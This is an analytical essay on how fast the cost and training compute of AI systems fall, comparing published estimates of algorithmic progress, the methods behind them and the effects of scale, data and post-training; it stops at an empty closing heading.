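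A buyer who has a fixed task, regularly tests new models and switches to the cheapest one that works can use the rate of price decline for that task. Buyers who switch less often will save less. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* describes Emberson and Roodman's measure as closer to a "quality-adjusted technological price frontier" than to the price of a product. Buyers who always want the best model face rising costs, since Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running the record-holding model on a benchmark grew 3-fold to 18-fold a year.

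A forecaster who wants to know when AI will do a particular job for less than a person charges also needs the rate per task, but the 13-fold average would usually mislead them. The right rate depends on how recently AI first reached the level the job requires. If the quarterly fall slows steadily from 66% to 32% over two years, as Emberson and Roodman's averages suggest, a newly reached level becomes about 350 times cheaper over that time. A level that AI reached two years ago becomes about 22 times cheaper over the next two years if the quarterly fall stays at 32%. The 13-fold average gives 169 times in both cases.

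## Why do estimates of algorithmic progress run from 2 to 60 times a year?

Some of the fall in AI prices comes from better algorithms, but Gundlach and colleagues could only infer how much by subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware. Most researchers who study algorithms instead estimate how fast the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls. Training compute is the total computation used to train an AI system. If a level takes 10²⁴ FLOP one year and 2 × 10²³ the next, algorithmic progress is 5 times a year, and the compute needed halves about every five months. Better training data also lowers the compute needed, and researchers mostly can't separate its effect from that of better algorithms in these estimates.

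Published estimates range from a little under 2 times a year, which halves the compute needed every 16 months, to about 60 times a year, which halves it every two months. Over three years, the slow rate cuts the compute needed about 5-fold and the fast rate about 200,000-fold.

### Two methods

The simpler method is the threshold method that Epoch AI used for token prices, applied to compute instead of price. It lists each system that reached a threshold with less compute than any earlier system. Suppose the first system used 10²⁵ FLOP in January 2023, another used 2 × 10²⁴ a year later, and a third used 5 × 10²³ a year after that. A system from mid-2024 that used 4 × 10²⁴ stays off the list, because an earlier one used less. The base-10 logarithms of the three amounts are 25.0, 24.3 and 23.7. A straight line through them falls by 0.65 a year, so progress is 10^0.65, or about 4.5 times a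 year.

The other method fits a statistical model to all the systems at once, whatever level they reached. In its simplest form,

performance = k × log(compute) + b.

Here k is the performance gained per unit of log(compute), and b is the quality of the algorithms, which rises over time. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers can reach the same performance with log(compute) lower by Δb/k. Suppose ten times the compute adds 5 points to a test score, and a year of better algorithms adds 3.5 points at the same compute. Progress is then 10^(3.5/5), or 5 times a year. If ten times the compute adds only 2.5 points, progress is 10^(3.5/2.5), or 25 times a year. Halving k squares the yearly factor, so a modest error in k becomes a much larger error in the rate.

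Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who has worked on several of these estimates, calls the threshold method "lines on a graph" and the statistical method "fancy statistics". The threshold method needs few assumptions but often relies on a handful of systems. The statistical method uses far more data, but its accuracy depends on the assumed equation.

### Image recognition, 2012 to 2022

Hernandez and Brown measured the compute needed to reach a fixed level of accuracy. They trained newer designs only until they matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 system that started the boom in neural networks, on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. The compute needed fell 44-fold in seven years, which they report as a halving every 16 months, or a 1.7-fold gain in efficiency per year. With a shorter AlexNet training run as the baseline, the drop is 30-fold, which would give a halving time of about 17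 months.

The newer designs weren't built to reach AlexNet's accuracy quickly, so the result also depends on tuning. When Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule that controls how fast a system adjusts during training, the measured efficiency of newer designs often rose 2-fold to 4-fold, with little change in final accuracy. The rate also varied by task. The compute needed to reach a harder ImageNet threshold halved every 17 months, while the compute needed to match an older translation system fell 61-fold in three years, a halving every 6 months.

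Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, applied the statistical method to the same test, using published results for 124 systems. In their equation, accuracy depends on effective compute and effective data, each of which rises with the date as well as with the amount used. The coefficient is 0.154 for the logarithm of compute and 0.159 for each year. Better algorithms therefore had the same effect as doubling compute every 0.693 × 0.154 / 0.159 = 0.67 years, or 8 months. They report 8.95 months because they averaged over many resampled versions of the data, a few of which give very long doubling times. The 95% interval is 3.6 to 25 months, which corresponds to progress of between 10 and 1.4 times a year.

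They also estimated how fast the compute needed falls at five different thresholds.

| ImageNet accuracy | Halving time (months) | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 7.5 | 3.1 |
| 80% | 6.7 | 3.5 |
| 84% | 5.4 | 4.7 |
| 88% | 0.67 | about 250,000 |

The halving time changes more than tenfold across the table, but nearly all of the change comes at the last step. Between 60% and 84%, the yearly gain varies by less than a factor of two. At 88% it jumps to 250,000-fold, which is not a plausible forecast. The figure is so large because 88% was about the best anyone had achieved, and older methods might never reach it with any realistic amount of compute.

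Erdil and Besiroglu's halving time at 60% accuracy is 7.7 months, less than half of Hernandez and Brown's 16 months. This weakens one of Erdil and Besiroglu's explanations for finding faster progress, which is that AlexNet's accuracy, about 63%, is an easy threshold and so hides progress. Their other explanation is that rebuilding old systems with modern software libraries makes them look better than they were. That can affect only the systems whose compute they inferred from training time, since a faster library doesn't change the number of operations. Much of the gap may come from comparing published systems instead of retraining them under common conditions.

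### Text prediction, 2012 to 2023

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, moved the statistical method to language. They collected about 230 systems that researchers had tested on predicting text from Wikipedia and from an older collection called Penn Treebank. Their equation comes from a known regularity in how prediction error falls as systems grow:

error = A / Nᵃ + B / Dᵇ.

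N is the size of the system, D is the amount of training text, and A, B, a and b are constants. In the formula, better algorithms have the same effect as increasing N and D by factors that grow exponentially over time. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the two growth rates add. The paper's central estimates are 0.06 a year for effective size and 0.90 for effective data. Together they make 0.96, which halves the compute needed every 8.7 months. The paper reports a median halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At the median, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.7 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3.

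The split between size and data is unreliable, because neither growth rate by itself differs clearly from zero. In the resampled data, a higher estimate for one comes with a lower estimate for the other, so their sum varies much less than either rate. The choice of equation matters more. Across the ten best-fitting versions, the median doubling time is 7.8 months, but the interval widens to between 1.5 and 17.6 months.

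Ho and colleagues also tried the threshold method in 2024, as a check. The halving time was 14.9 months for systems that matched Megatron-LM, 5.9 months for GPT-2 and 6.9 months for Gopher. The two most different results come from nearly the same threshold. Systems counted as matching Megatron-LM if their prediction error was between 2.87 and 3.06, and as matching GPT-2 if it was between 2.79 and 2.93. These ranges overlap, and a difference that small shouldn't change the rate of progress by a factor of 2.5. More likely, each trend was fitted to too few systems.

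The estimate of 3 times a year covers only pre-training, the stage in which a system learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, the later stages that teach a system to follow instructions or to reason at length before it answers. Developers have put much of their effort into post-training since 2024, so the estimate may be accurate for pre-training and still be a poor guide to what recent systems can do.

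### One dataset, 3 to 20 times a year

Text-prediction scores don't capture the gains from post-training, and most tests of broader abilities become too easy within a year or two. To address both problems, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale for 179 AI systems. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on that scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

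They then estimated k and b separately. To find k, they compared systems of different sizes within the same family, which share algorithms and data and differ mainly in compute. Only three families had enough public data, all versions of Meta's Llama with four systems each. The average k was 0.168. With k fixed, they worked out b for the systems that had led the field and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. Progress is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times a year.

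The rest of the paper shows how much depends on those twelve Llama systems.

| How they estimated the value of compute | k | Yearly factor | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama family | 0.18 | 5 | 2–10 |
| Llama 2 family | 0.20 | 4 | 1–10 |
| Llama 3.1 family | 0.12 | 20 | 7–50 |
| All systems, ignoring release dates | 0.22 | 2.7 | 1.1–6.5 |
| All systems, with release date in the regression | about 0.12 | 20 | 7–40 |

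The last two rows use much the same data. Newer systems tend to have both more compute and better algorithms. If the regression leaves out release dates, the gains from better algorithms look like gains from compute, so k comes out too high and the rate of progress too low. Adding the release date should correct this, but compute and date have risen together so closely that it is hard to separate their effects. Ho and colleagues can't explain why Llama 3.1 gives such a low k, and they trust it less than the other two. They kept it because they had no strong reason to drop it.

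The threshold method, applied to ten overlapping bands of capability, gave yearly factors of 2, 2, 3, 5, 10, 10, 20, 40, 300 and 400. Two adjacent bands, 0.9 to 1.2 and 1.2 to 1.5, gave 3 and 400. The median is 10 but the mean is 79, and the choice between them matters a great deal in the fastest estimate.

### Catching up with the frontier

Ho's essay for Epoch AI lists a 2025 estimate by Aaron Scher, with a median of 16 times a year. The estimate is for catch-up progress, meaning how quickly others can reach a capability with less compute after someone first reaches it. Scher separates this from frontier progress, meaning how much algorithmic improvements speed up progress in the most capable systems for a given growth in compute.

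Catch-up could well be faster than frontier progress. Developers can use distillation, which trains a small system on the output of a larger one, and those who follow already know that the goal is achievable. Ho cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the system it copied and used 3% of the training compute. That 3% leaves out the compute used to train the original, so the saving is available only to developers who have the original and doesn't help those trying to surpass it. But frontier progress could instead be faster if extra compute brings less and less improvement at the top. Matching a small gain from better algorithms would then take an enormous amount of extra compute.

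Scher argues that an estimate of catch-up should include distilled systems, since older systems will normally help to train newer ones. In 2025, Ho and colleagues left distilled systems out of their main estimate because they wanted to measure the effect of compute in the final training run. Including them lowered the rate only from 6 to 5 times a year, although Ho and colleagues note that companies often don't disclose whether a system is distilled.

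Scher took compute figures from Epoch AI's database for systems released from 2023 to 2025, and scores from an index that averages ten benchmarks. He set a threshold at every fifth point of the index and fitted a line at each of the twelve thresholds that had enough systems. The slopes give estimates of algorithmic progress from 2 to about 30,000 times a year, and the headline estimate depends on how they are combined.

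| How the twelve rates are combined | Yearly factor | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 16 | 3.0 |
| Average of the logarithms, equal weights | 30 | 2.4 |
| Average of the logarithms, Scher's weights | 57 | 2.1 |
| Average of the yearly factors | 2,531 | 1.1 |

The plain average of the yearly factors is useless here because one threshold accounts for 99% of it. Averaging the logarithms is the same as averaging growth rates, which is the better way to combine trends, as the prices of Blok's computer parts showed, but the same threshold still dominates. At that threshold, 45 points, the line runs through six systems released in under seven months of 2025 and falls by a factor of 30,000 a year. Without that threshold, the equal-weight average drops from 30 to 16, the same as the median, and the average with Scher's weights drops from 57 to 25. More than half of the gap between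 his two headline figures therefore comes from under seven months of data at one threshold.

His weights are also a judgement. He gave the lowest thresholds the least weight and excluded those at 50 points and above, where each line had only two or three systems. Leaving them out is reasonable, but weighting all twelve thresholds equally would give about half his headline rate.

### Objections to the fast estimate

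One critic argued that the results came mainly from Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had reportedly made up for inefficient algorithms with huge amounts of compute. Any competent model released later would then appear to be a major algorithmic advance. Ho illustrates the same problem with GPT-5, which appeared a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. If that fivefold monthly gain continued for a year, the total would be 5¹², or about 244 million times.

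Scher reran the analysis without the two disputed systems. The weighted average fell from 57 to 44 times a year, and the median stayed at 16. With only Grok 3 removed, the line at 45 points still fell about 3,300-fold a year. The critic accepted that the original claim was wrong, but pointed out that the drop in the average was still large for removing two systems. The critic also proposed separate estimates for catching up with inefficient leaders and with efficient ones, since a single average describes neither. Separate estimates seem right, but public data can't support them, because the companies behind the most efficient leading systems rarely disclose their compute. Scher notes that OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, so including it would have made the line less steep.

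He also tried stricter and looser standards for the compute figures.

| Systems included | Median | Average with Scher's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Only those with confident compute estimates | 13 | 47 |
| Confident and likely (the main result) | 16 | 57 |
| All with any estimate | 70 | 55 |

The uncertain compute figures add several implausibly steep lines at the top of the index, and these change the median more than fivefold, even though a median is usually more robust than a weighted average. The weighted average hardly changes, but only because Scher had given those thresholds no weight.

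Errors in the compute figures can also inflate estimates of progress, because the threshold method tends to pick systems whose compute is underestimated, just as it picks models with lucky scores. Suppose ten systems used the same compute, and the estimates are typically off by a factor of three either way. The lowest estimate will on average be about five times too low. If one system meets a threshold at the start and ten do a year later, the trend line would show roughly fivefold progress when there was none. An early version of Scher's analysis gave about 200 times a year because of a few wrong database entries, which he then corrected.

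Other objections concern what the scores measure. Recent developers may tune their systems to the benchmarks, and the index includes tasks such as using software tools, which few developers trained for in 2023. Recent systems also do more work per answer. Scher compared two systems that Alibaba released seven and a half months apart. The newer one took one-eleventh as much compute to train and scored higher, which fits his fast trend. But it wrote about seven times as many tokens on the index's questions and, at the prices he thought fairest, cost $38 to test, about 11 times the $3.40 for the older one.

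Scher counts the switch to reasoning as algorithmic progress, and thinks the compute used to run a model is usually too small to matter for the risks he has in mind. The critic replied that training compute used to be a good proxy for the total compute a capability requires, but no longer is. The critic's argument is stronger for anyone who plans to use the system heavily. They eventually agreed on the main point, that 3 times a year is too low for catch-up progress. The critic found the rates in the middle of the index, 16 to 26 times a year, reasonable or slightly high.

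### When better-funded laboratories also have better algorithms

The 2024 equation used in the statistical method also wrongly assumes that algorithms improve with the date alone, so that every laboratory has equally good algorithms at any moment. According to Ho's essay for Epoch AI, the researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could make the estimated rate much too fast or much too slow, and that the true rate might be as little as a ninth of the published one, which would mean a halving only about every six years. Ho calls the criticism potentially devastating.

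The bias can run either way. For example, suppose ten times the compute really adds 4 points to a score and a year of better algorithms adds 2. True progress is then 10^(2/4), or 3.2 times a year.

- If laboratories with ten times the compute also have algorithms a year ahead of the others, their systems score 6 points higher, not 4. A regression on compute and date finds a k of 6 and a rate of 10^(2/6), or 2.2 times a year.
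- If laboratories with a tenth of the compute are the ones a year ahead, because they have had to be efficient, ten times the compute seems to add only 2 points. The regression then gives 10 times a year.

A good fit can't show which of the three cases is true, because the data would fit equally well in all of them. Estimating k from systems within a family avoids this problem, since one laboratory made them all with the same methods. This is an advantage of the 2025 paper's approach over the 2024 one, though the 2025 paper relies on only twelve systems.

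Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker estimate algorithmic progress at 3 times a year, with an interval of 2 to 40. Their estimate appears in Ho's table, which is also the source of several rows below.

| Estimate | What it covers | Method | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | Threshold | 1.7 | – |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition, from 2012 | Statistical | 2.5 | 1.4–10 |
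| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | Statistical | 3 | 1.8–6.3, later 1.5–64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Mostly pre-training | Statistical | 3 | 2–40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Many benchmarks, from 2023 | Statistical | 6 | 1–50 |
| Same | Same | Threshold | 10 | 2–400 |
| Same | Same | Regression with date | 20 | 7–40 |
| Scher | Ten-benchmark index, 2023–2025 | Threshold | 16–57 | 2–30,000 |

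Some of the ranges are 95% intervals for a single fit, while those for the threshold method show the spread between thresholds. The 2024 interval widened when it was recalculated with updated data.

Ho's table also has figures for post-training, which don't fit in this one. Davidson and colleagues estimated gains of 5-fold to 30-fold for individual techniques, and Ho and a colleague estimated a gain of about 10-fold from the first reasoning systems. These are one-time gains, not yearly rates. Anthropic has published an informal estimate of 3 times a year for post-training, with no supporting reasoning.

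The low estimates mostly come from older data and a single task, and the high ones from recent systems and broad benchmarks. Because the systems and the tests changed together, we can't tell from the table whether algorithms have started to improve faster. The newer scores also include the benefits of post-training, while the compute figures mostly leave out the compute it used. Scher thinks this omission is under 10% for most of his systems, though not for Grok 4. If a developer used as much compute for post-training as for pre-training, the compute figure would be half the true amount, and the system would look twice as efficient as it was.

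### New methods at the old level, or old methods at the new one

Threshold-based estimates measure how much less compute new methods need to reach an old result. Researchers can also estimate how much more compute old methods would need to reach a new result. The two answers match only if an improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Suppose an old method needs 10²⁰ FLOP to reach 60% on a test and a new one needs 10¹⁹, a 10-fold saving. If the old method would need 10²⁴ FLOP to reach 80% and the new one needs 10²¹, the saving is 1,000-fold.

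Hernandez and Brown recognized that their 44-fold figure leaves out whatever compute AlexNet itself saved over earlier methods, because nobody had scaled those up to AlexNet's accuracy. They guess that scaling up DQN, an earlier game-playing system, to match AlphaGo at Go could have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more, so they think 44-fold may greatly understate progress in image recognition. However, their estimate of effective compute for the largest AI experiments uses a gain measured at AlexNet's level, 25-fold by 2018, as a stand-in for the gain at the 2018 frontier. Comparisons with much older methods also become meaningless at some point, since a method that amounts to trying every possibility would need an astronomical amount of compute. In such cases, they recommend plotting the full curves of performance against compute instead of quoting one ratio.

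Estimates of how much compute old methods would need to reach a new level of performance are nearly always extrapolations. Ho and colleagues calculated in 2024 that algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 improved performance as much as using 22,000 times more compute would have. They found no gain of even 10,000-fold in their data, and they didn't expect to, since hardly anyone in 2014 would have used that much compute on the methods of the time.

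A later case requires less extrapolation. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but scored far higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In an essay for Epoch AI, Ho used the scores of OpenAI's other non-reasoning GPT systems to estimate how much compute would have closed the gap, and got a rate of 2 to 5 times a year. Over five years, that compounds to between 32-fold and about 3,000-fold. The estimate compares only one pair of systems on one test, and the newer system had the benefit of reasoning.

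Which rate to use depends on the purpose. A government that wants to know how soon a small group could train a copy of today's best system needs the rate at which new methods reduce the compute required to reach an old level of capability. Scher estimates this at 16 to 57 times a year. A forecaster who wants to know how much further a leading laboratory could get with the compute it already has needs the rate at the new level, and a fast rate of catching up is weak evidence of that rate.

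## Does algorithmic progress have a rate of its own?

Forecasters often treat algorithmic progress as a trend separate from the growth of compute and multiply the two to get effective compute. This works only if an improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. If it saves more at larger scales, the measured rate depends partly on how fast developers add compute, and it can stay high even in years when nobody improves the algorithms. The measured rate also depends on the baseline algorithm.

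### Putting the old parts back

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They wanted to know which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues calculated in 2024. Gundlach also led *The Price of Progress*, but this study concerns training compute, not prices.

They compared two kinds of neural network. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory of what came before. A Transformer, introduced in 2017, compares all the tokens in a passage with one another. Nearly all current language models are Transformers.

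The researchers replaced the components of a small modern Transformer with older ones, one at a time, retrained the model each time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same prediction error. The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from changing where the network rescales its internal numbers. A newer optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the network during training) gave a 1.67-fold gain, and a newer way of encoding word order gave a 1.44-fold gain. When they put four old components back at once, to approximate a Transformer of 2017, the modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient, much less than the separate gains suggest.

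To reach a prediction error of 5.3, an easy target, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the complete modern Transformer. The researchers took estimates from other studies for improvements they couldn't test:

- 2-fold for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token
- about 3-fold for better training data
- about 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens

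Multiplying all of these gives a gain of 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

### An advantage that grows with compute

At a harder target, a prediction error of 4.4, the LSTM needed 29 times as much compute as the Transformer. The researchers trained both kinds of network at many sizes to see how the gap grows. No system can predict text perfectly, and they put the unavoidable part of the error at 1.9. They found that the rest falls as a power of the compute C:

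Transformer: error − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: error − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Setting the two equal shows that, to reach the same error, the LSTM needs compute proportional to the Transformer's compute to the power 0.093 / 0.067 = 1.39. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows as its compute to the power 0.39, or about 2.4-fold for each tenfold increase. The 2017-style Transformer's exponent, 0.089, is close to the modern one's 0.093, so Gundlach and colleagues treat the newer components as giving about the same benefit at every scale.

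The other change that depends on scale is a recipe for dividing compute between a larger network and more training text. With ten times the compute, a 2020 recipe by Kaplan and colleagues makes the network 5.4 times as large and uses 1.9 times as much text. The Chinchilla recipe, which replaced it in 2022, increases each by a factor of about 3.2. The two recipes perform similarly at the scales Kaplan's team tested, but the older one wastes more and more compute beyond them. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this loss from published formulas instead of training networks. They assumed that developers followed the first recipe and then the second, although they don't know what many developers did.

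They extended both trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the compute of notable AI systems in 2023.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the gain in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan recipe to Chinchilla | 3.7 | 16% |
| Newer components and mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| All | 3,360 | 100% |

Because the gains multiply, their shares must be calculated from logarithms. The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the 3,360-fold total. The 22,000-fold gain to be explained is still 6.5 times as large as that total.

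Gundlach and colleagues report their total as a rate of 2.1 times a year, compared with 2.8 in the 2024 estimate. These rates aren't directly comparable, because Gundlach and colleagues spread their 3,360-fold total over the eleven years from 2012, while the 22,000-fold total covers only the nine years from 2014. Over nine years, a 3,360-fold total would be 2.5 times a year.

### Measured progress without new inventions

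Suppose a developer switches to a new algorithm, and the old one would need 10 times as much compute to match it. Suppose also that this advantage grows as compute to the power 0.2. The developer then keeps the new algorithm and multiplies its compute by 4.1 each year, the growth rate Gundlach and colleagues use for notable AI systems.

After one year, the advantage is 4.1^0.2 = 1.33 times as large, so the old algorithm would need 13 times as much compute. After five years, it would need 41 times as much. Efficiency relative to the old algorithm improves by a factor of about 1.3 a year, doubling every 29 months, even without any new invention since the switch. With the exponent of 0.39 from the LSTM experiment, the same calculation gives a factor of 1.7 a year.

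With a different baseline, the rate is zero. If the baseline is the new algorithm itself, the gain stays at a factor of 1. If the developer also adds an improvement that halves the compute needed at every scale, the gain over the version without it stays at a factor of 2, however much compute the developer adds each year.

Gundlach and colleagues give a real example of this with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers trained with increasing compute. The models' efficiency grows about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays constant at twice that of ordinary Transformers.

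The rate of zero depends on the mixture-of-experts gain being the same at every scale, which may be wrong. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (Forethought, 2026) cites one study that estimates a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that estimates a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. In both, the gain keeps growing with compute, so using ordinary Transformers as the baseline would also give a positive rate. The choice of baseline still matters, because the rate is zero for any baseline whose efficiency keeps pace with the newer system.

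The rate depends as much on the amount of compute as on the baseline. The next table shows the gain over an LSTM under different assumptions. Forethought used an earlier version of the LSTM study with somewhat different fits, so the rows marked "earlier" aren't exactly comparable with the others.

| Compute | Gain over an LSTM | Period | Halving time of compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP | About 20 | Ten years | 28 months |
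| Fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP (earlier) | 155 | 2017–2025 | 13 months |
| Growing to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 3,360 | 2012–2023 | 11 months |
| Growing with the trend to 2025 (earlier) | 21,400 | 2017–2025 | 7 months |

Gundlach and colleagues point out that the 20-fold gain at 10¹⁶ FLOP is smaller than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law over the same ten years, assuming a doubling every two years. The usual claim that algorithms improve much faster than hardware may therefore not hold for someone who trains only small systems. Even the rates at fixed compute come mostly from the switch to Transformers, so they describe one large step spread over several years.

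### Three estimates that agree

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that three published rates describe different things, though they seem to confirm each other. The rates are the 2024 estimate, the one in *The Price of Progress*, and a guess by Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic.

| Estimate | Yearly factor | Halving time | What falls | Byrnes's explanation |
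|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8 | 8 months | Training compute for a fixed prediction error | Two changes whose advantage grows with compute |
| Amodei, 2025 | About 4 | 6 months | Compute or money for a fixed result | Partly gains that also count as more or better hardware |
| *The Price of Progress* | About 3 | 7.5 months | Cost of running a model at a fixed score | Small models trained on the output of ever better large ones |

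Byrnes's explanation of Amodei's figure is the weakest of the three. He calculates that fourfold progress each year for seven years would total about 16,000-fold, which he finds unbelievable. But Amodei was guessing the rate at the time, not an average over seven years. Byrnes says the total must still be at least 3,000-fold. He also says that he remains confused by the claim and has never trained a language model.

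A commenter also objected to Byrnes's explanation of *The Price of Progress*, arguing that training small models on a large model's output helps only once, when developers first adopt the method. Byrnes replied that a better large model gives a better small one, so a small model can keep passing thresholds that used to require a bigger one. This seems right for the cost of running models, as long as the large models keep improving.

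Byrnes doesn't need all three explanations to be correct. If the rates measure different quantities, they can't confirm one another even when they agree, just as a two-year doubling of transistors can't confirm a two-year doubling of operations per dollar. The agreement is also loose, because the 95% interval of the 2024 estimate runs from under 2 to more than 5 times a year, and almost any guess of "several times a year" would have matched it. The factor of 3 in *The Price of Progress* also depends on an assumed fall in hardware prices.

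Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 system, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training nanochat costs about $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2, a 600-fold fall in seven years. He attributes 6-fold to cheaper hardware, 5-fold to better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold to better use of the hardware and 8-fold to better data. These factors multiply to 600, but he chose them to fit his account. The total alone supports only a combined rate for everything except hardware, about 100-fold in seven years, or 1.9-fold a year.

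### Which estimates scale dependence affects

The growing advantage of Transformers inflates estimates of how much compute old methods would need to reach a new level of performance, such as the 22,000-fold figure. It can't inflate a threshold estimate in the same way, because at a fixed level of performance the switch from LSTMs to Transformers saves compute once, and training larger systems later doesn't increase that saving. The size of the saving does depend on the level chosen, as the 7.9-fold and 29-fold results show.

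It's less clear how much of the 8-month halving time comes from this effect. Byrnes calls that figure mostly an artefact of the method. A commenter replied that the data include many systems from after 2018, trained at different dates and with different amounts of compute, so the regression shouldn't show any progress if later systems were no better than earlier ones with the same compute. The commenter conceded that the results are very noisy because compute and date are so closely correlated. The equation doesn't help settle the question, since it gives old and new algorithms the same exponents and has no term for an advantage that grows with scale. A direct test would need systems from the same period with very different amounts of compute, and Ho and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they had too few such systems.

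Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, criticises the same regression for a different reason. He suggests that it may overstate the rate of progress ninefold. In experiments that hold the algorithm fixed, the avoidable part of the prediction error falls in inverse proportion to the amount of training text raised to the power 0.37, whereas the regression gives a power of only about 0.04. The rate of progress is the yearly improvement divided by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small makes the rate nine times too high.

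Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, because the studies differ in many other ways. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the systems in their data. Whitfill also ran simulations with a true rate of 45% a year, using the dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' data. The regression estimated 93% when developers with better algorithms tended to use less data, and 16.5% when they tended to use more. He recommends experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random. Gundlach and colleagues avoided the same bias by training every system under common conditions, so no developer chose the compute to suit the algorithm.

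### The role of better data

The 3,360-fold total leaves out better training data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that data accounts for much of what people call algorithmic progress. He points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better, which he attributes to training text aimed at the skills that benchmarks test. He writes from experience and doesn't measure the effect, but he proposes measuring it by training models with an old recipe and a new one, each on old data and on new data, with the same compute.

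Patel and Han (2026) ran such an experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one published training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained systems on different combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Prediction errors on different texts aren't comparable, so they scored the systems on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. At the largest compute budget, better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. Changing both multiplied efficiency by 1.57 a year, halving the compute needed every 18 months, which is far slower than a 3-fold improvement a year.

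The experiment supports Millidge for small systems, but the result may not hold for large ones. A small network has little capacity to spare, so it gains a lot from carefully filtered text. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which claims that this gain shrinks as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. The gain from Transformers, by contrast, grows with scale. Patel and Han also note that some recipe improvements matter mainly because they keep very large training runs from failing, a benefit that an experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP can't detect.

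The size of the data effect also depends on how researchers measure performance. Training on text written to teach mathematics or programming should raise benchmark scores a lot but do little to help a model predict Wikipedia articles. Byrnes therefore thinks the 2024 estimate, which used prediction error, includes little of the data effect. Ho and colleagues say their measured gains include both better algorithms and better data, in unknown proportions. Estimates based on benchmarks probably include more of the data effect, which may be one reason they tend to give faster rates.

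### How strong is the evidence?

The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so an estimate for 2023 extends the trend by about five orders of magnitude, and small errors in the exponents become large. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% either way, keeping the measured error at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The total gain then ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, or from 1.7 to 2.6 times a year over eleven years. The central figure is fairly close to the 22,000-fold estimate, but the range includes many other estimates too, so this agreement isn't strong support for the extrapolation. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain across this range.

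The gap between the exponents is only 0.026, while published exponents for Transformers alone range from 0.092 to 0.154, depending on the training text and how researchers split it into tokens. Using the same text for both networks removes much of this variation. However, researchers have spent years learning how to train larger Transformers and have done little such work on LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap.

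*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) had already found evidence of the effect. It divides improvements into those that depend on compute and those that don't. In its small-scale tests, the compute-dependent improvements did nothing or slightly reduced performance, while the compute-independent ones helped at every scale tested. It estimates that switching from LSTMs to Transformers gave a 20-fold to 50-fold gain at around 10¹⁹ FLOP. This is below the 77-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate for 2017, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

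In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho accepts that both data and scale dependence matter, and writes that almost all existing estimates, including his own, were misleading about what drives progress. He criticises the long extrapolation and thinks the LSTM experiment needs repeating with far more compute. He also doubts that either explanation accounts for everything. In the year before he wrote, for example, AI systems improved without much growth in training compute, and scale dependence can't explain that improvement.

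Ho's best guess is still that the compute needed falls about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. This doesn't contradict the LSTM study's rate of 2.1, because that study stops in 2023 and leaves out better data and post-training, which Ho includes. But at 10 times a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho finds that implausible for changes in algorithms alone, so most of his rate has to come from data, post-training and scale.

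### If compute stopped growing

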